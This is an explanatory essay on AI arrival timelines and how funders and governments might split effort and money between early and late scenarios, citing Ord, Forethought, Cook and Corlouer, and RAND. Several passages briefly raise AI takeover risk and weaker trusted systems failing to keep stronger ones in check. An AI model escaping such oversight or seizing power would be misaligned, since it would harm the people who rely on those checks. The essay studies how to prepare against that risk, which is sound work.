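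Ord forecasts when we will have AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years away to 100. He thinks everyone's forecast should be about this wide. Well-informed people disagree so much that anyone with a narrow forecast is claiming to see more clearly than most of them, and many of them have wide forecasts themselves. People who have seen unreleased systems might reasonably be more confident, but few ministers or funders have seen them.

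In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin 2026), Ord says that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive doesn't justify choosing the most convenient date. He gives the example of a town near a volcano. Some experts expect an eruption within a year, and others expect it in ten years or more. A year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan now. But if it only makes that plan and the volcano stays quiet for ten years, it will have wasted the time it had to build the earthworks.

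Waiting for experts to agree won't work either. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until transformative AI has almost arrived, when only crude and hasty responses will be possible.

### What each date calls for

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 world, the most useful plans rely on safety techniques that already exist. Recruiting school and university students is worth much more in the later worlds, because the students have time to become researchers or officials. The same goes for supporting candidates for minor political offices, who may hold important ones by 2035. Building an AI safety community in China would also take a long time, and China is more likely to lead in AI in the later worlds.

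The later advanced AI arrives, the less the world will resemble today's. Ord points out that by 2035 different companies may be in front, and American limits on chip exports may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry of its own. Unemployment might be high enough to make strict AI laws popular. Plans that depend on particular companies or politicians therefore lose value if AI arrives late, while some ideas that look hopeless now could become practical. For example, Ord says in Wiblin's interview that Europe has no reason to start building an alternative to American AI if transformative AI is two years away, but that doing so could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away.

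### The case for favouring early arrival

Society is least prepared for AI that arrives soon. Forethought expects the risk of an AI takeover to be higher if AI arrives early, partly because AI would then probably improve faster once it automated its own research. People would have less time to notice problems, and the weaker AI systems they trust might not be able to keep the stronger ones in check.

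Few people work on these problems now, so one more researcher would make more difference if advanced AI arrives early than if it arrives late, when governments and donors will have had years to notice the danger. Work on early arrival is also more concrete, because engineers can test safeguards on current systems, which will probably resemble a dangerous system built in 2028 more closely than one built in 2045.

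### The case against

However, an early arrival may not leave time to change much. Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before a very early arrival, because new projects need staff and new researchers need training. A later arrival would give funding and the number of people working on the problem time to grow. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At 15% a year, it would be four times as large in a decade, although movements can also shrink or drift from their goals.

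Forethought also estimates that a future in which people avoid a takeover would be worth 30% to 50% more if AI research became automated in 2035 instead of 2027, mainly because a sudden early change would make it easier for a few people to seize power. On those figures, someone who could lower the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world should focus on the 2027 world only if they could lower the risk there by at least 1.3 to 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet this condition, but funders probably don't.

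These estimates depend on contestable judgements. Forethought values the 2045 future less than the 2035 one mainly because it expects authoritarian governments, such as China's, to have more influence by 2045. Someone who is less worried about that, or who thinks American companies could be just as dangerous, would give late arrival more weight.

Another danger of favouring early arrival is that people may never start slow work. Ord almost didn't write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might come too soon for it to matter. The book had time to persuade many people to work on these risks, yet he later ruled out writing another book for the same reason, which he now thinks was a mistake. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. A new book would therefore keep about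 80% of its expected value.

By this reasoning, if a five-year project has a 20% chance of finishing too late, it is a better choice than a quick one if it would do more than 25% more good when it finishes in time (1/0.8 = 1.25). If the chance of being too late were 50%, it would have to do more than twice as much good. Ord tells Wiblin that this is a small obstacle for projects that might do ten or 100 times as much good, such as founding an organisation or negotiating a treaty. He adds that you might feel foolish if AI arrived in the fourth year of your project, but that wouldn't mean you had chosen badly.

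The 80% figure is an upper limit in many cases, because it leaves out the advantage of working on safety while few others do. Ord says this advantage sometimes outweighs the loss from being too late. He guesses that if your best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be best about half the time after accounting for both effects.

Ord thinks governments give far too little attention to the chance that AI arrives very soon, and that people who already work on AI safety may give it too much.

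### Dividing a budget

Suppose a funder has $90 million to divide between preparing for early arrival and preparing for late arrival. Assume that returns are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of the money spent on a scenario does the same amount of good. Going from $10 million to $20 million then helps as much as going from $40 million to $80 million. Let p be the probability of early arrival, x the share of the budget that goes to it, and E and L the value of work in the early and late scenarios. The funder wants to maximise

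p × E × ln(x) + (1 − p) × L × ln(1 − x).

This is highest when the last dollar does equal good in both scenarios, which happens when

x = pE / [pE + (1 − p)L].

Each scenario's share of the budget is proportional to its probability multiplied by the value of work in it. If early arrival has a 20% chance and work in that scenario is worth twice as much as in the late one, the early scenario has a weight of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the late one has a weight of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Early arrival therefore gets a third of the $90 million budget, or $30 million.

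The table shows how the early share changes with the probability and with the relative value of the work.

| Chance of early arrival | Early work worth half as much | Equally valuable | Twice as much | Five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 21% |
| 20% | 11% | 20% | 33% | 56% |
| 50% | 33% | 50% | 67% | 83% |

If early work is worth twice as much as late work, raising the probability of early arrival from 5% to 50% raises the share of effort for early arrival from about 10% to 67%. The relative value of early work can matter as much as the probability. At a 20% chance of early arrival, the share is 11% if early work is worth half as much as late work and 56% if it is worth five times as much. Funders argue about dates far more than about this relative value, although Forethought's reasoning suggests it differs between researchers and funders.

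The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer:

- **Later budgets.** If AI doesn't arrive early, the funder may have another $90 million to spend in five years. Late arrival could then receive money from both budgets, but early arrival only from today's. A third of the combined $180 million is $60 million, so two-thirds of today's budget should go to early arrival. This assumes that work for late arrival can wait. A treaty that takes 15 years to negotiate can't.
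- **Work that helps in both cases.** Forethought notes that researchers who prepare for early arrival can move to other problems if AI takes longer. Suppose a dollar of early work also does a quarter as much good as a dollar of late work if AI arrives late. The best amount for early arrival rises from $30 million to $40 million.
- **Minimum sizes.** If an emergency testing centre costs $50 million and half a centre is useless, spending $30 million on it achieves nothing. Logarithmic returns rule this out by assumption. They also imply that spending nothing on a scenario is infinitely bad, so the formula never tells anyone to give up on one, even if nothing could help in time.
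- **Other people's money.** The formula gives the right share for the whole field. Suppose other funders already spend $900 million and half of it goes to early arrival. If the right share is a third, our funder should put all $90 million into late arrival.

### Specialists in a balanced whole

The last of these points also applies to people. Suppose an engineer could do ten units of good a year by improving safeguards on current systems, but only two by building an institution for the 2040s, and the reverse is true of a civil servant. If both divide their time equally, they produce six units for early arrival and six for late arrival. If each works only on what they do best, they produce ten for each.

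Ord recommends this kind of specialisation. He tells Wiblin that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is preparing for every plausible arrival date, but that no individual has to prepare for all of them. A person who can achieve something now should carry on, and a person with a rare chance to reach a powerful position over ten years shouldn't give it up because AI might arrive first.

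Nobody manages the whole portfolio of safety work. Ord isn't sure whether the safety community is hedging against early arrival or betting on it, because it is hard to know what everyone is doing. If many people follow the same argument for preparing for early arrival, each may think they are filling a gap without realizing that the others are filling it too. A public list of projects and the dates by which they should produce results would help and cost little.

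### Which work to do first

The order of the work matters as well as its division. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that we are nearsighted about distant dangers. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may find that another kind was the real danger, or that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway. The same work is usually worth more later, when people understand the problem.

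Some work is worth more if it is done early. Correcting a movement's direction sooner saves more effort. Skills are more useful when people learn them at the start of their careers, and an hour spent recruiting might lead to 100 hours of other people's work. Some research also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before. Ord thought it plausible that research on specific dangers in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much as it would be later. He therefore recommended more groundwork over the following decade and more research on specific dangers after that.

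That decade is over. The experts Ord cited in 2014 expected roughly human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, which was at least 25 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now about 12 years away, so his argument supports much more direct work today than it did then. It still supports some groundwork, because he thinks there is an even chance that transformative AI arrives after 2038.

### How fast to spend the money

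*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models how quickly funders should spend their savings. In the model, a single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Each year she can pay for safety research, pay for influence over how companies develop AI, or invest the money. Research and influence make the world better prepared. As preparedness grows, the chance of success rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. The funder doesn't know when AGI will arrive, so the model weights the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives that year.

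Cook and Corlouer tentatively conclude that funders should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that funders were spending at most 3% at the time. When making AGI safe is moderately difficult, the best rate for the rest of the 2020s is about 30% a year if the median arrival date is 2030, 12% if it is 2040 and 10% if it is 2050. The best plan is usually 5% to 15% better than spending only investment returns.

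A small fund may do better to save until it can afford the preparations that make a large difference, while a rich one should spend quickly. If funders had a clear warning a year before AGI and could spend a fifth of their money in that year, the chance of success would be 56% higher, in relative terms, than with no warning. They would need a plan for that year in advance, and making one is another job for people preparing for early arrival.

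*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* puts the heaviest spending after the most likely arrival date, which one commenter found very counterintuitive. This can make sense because most of the probability can fall well after the most likely year. In Kokotajlo's March forecast, the most likely year was 2028, but the chance of arrival by then was only 27%. A funder who had spent everything by 2028 would have had nothing left for the other 73% of cases.

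The model has more serious weaknesses. Its inputs are mostly guesses, and Cook and Corlouer say it deals poorly with research that others fund, which matters most if AI arrives late. Savings are also riskier than a steady rate of return suggests. The essay named the FTX Foundation as one of the field's main funders, and the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt less than three weeks later.

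*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the same model to estimate how much a funder gains by revising her spending plan when she changes her mind about the date. If she was almost certain of a medium timeline and becomes convinced of a short one, revising the plan improves her prospects by 40%, compared with only 20% for a change in the opposite direction. In this model, a funder therefore loses more by wrongly planning for a later date than for an early one, which is a modest argument for leaning towards early arrival.

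### Principles for governments

The RAND Corporation's April 2026 report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, gives governments advice that doesn't depend on a single arrival date. It recommends that they treat the shift towards earlier forecasts as a real signal, accept that experts may disagree until events settle the question, give funding priority to measures that are useful whenever AI arrives, and match the timing of each response to its policy area. Language models did most of the drafting, while RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

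RAND considers some measures useful under almost any forecast, including technical expertise inside government, tests of AI systems and forums for international talks. The first two also appear in the joint essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if advanced AI is coming soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it isn't. RAND wants governments to say openly which policies depend on when advanced AI arrives, so that they know what to reconsider when forecasts change.

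| Policy area | When RAND thinks governments should act | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | When a system shows a dangerous ability, even before its release | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it exists |
| Research, computing and training | Continuously, whatever the forecasts | Projects take years, and stopping and starting wastes money |
| Jobs and welfare | When wages, employment or productivity change, using systems built in advance | The effects are measurable, but new benefits and retraining take years to set up |

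For safety and security, RAND tells governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being unprepared for a dangerous ability would do far more harm than building a testing agency too early. The report also warns that this kind of argument can justify almost any precaution, and that premature rules can protect large companies from competition and discourage an unknowable amount of research. The argument is much stronger for a testing agency, which is cheap and useful anyway, than for expensive restrictions.

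RAND's advice on research depends on its goal of keeping the United States ahead in AI, which leads it to recommend steady support for American AI under every forecast. Someone who thinks the race itself is the main danger would support steady funding for safety research but not for faster chips.

RAND also suggests events that should make governments revise their assumptions, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks or automating more than half of AI research. It advises against automatic responses to these events, because AI has already passed many remarkable milestones without much change in policy, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. But the same history could also support automatic responses, because if governments tend to ignore milestones, a rule triggered by AI capabilities may be the only kind that works in time.

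Some leaders of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029. RAND warns that if they are right, many of the preparations it recommends may not be ready in time, and it advises governments to start immediately with whatever they can finish quickly. A country that plans to build a testing agency over five years should also decide which existing staff would examine a dangerous model if one appeared next month, and who could order a company to switch it off.
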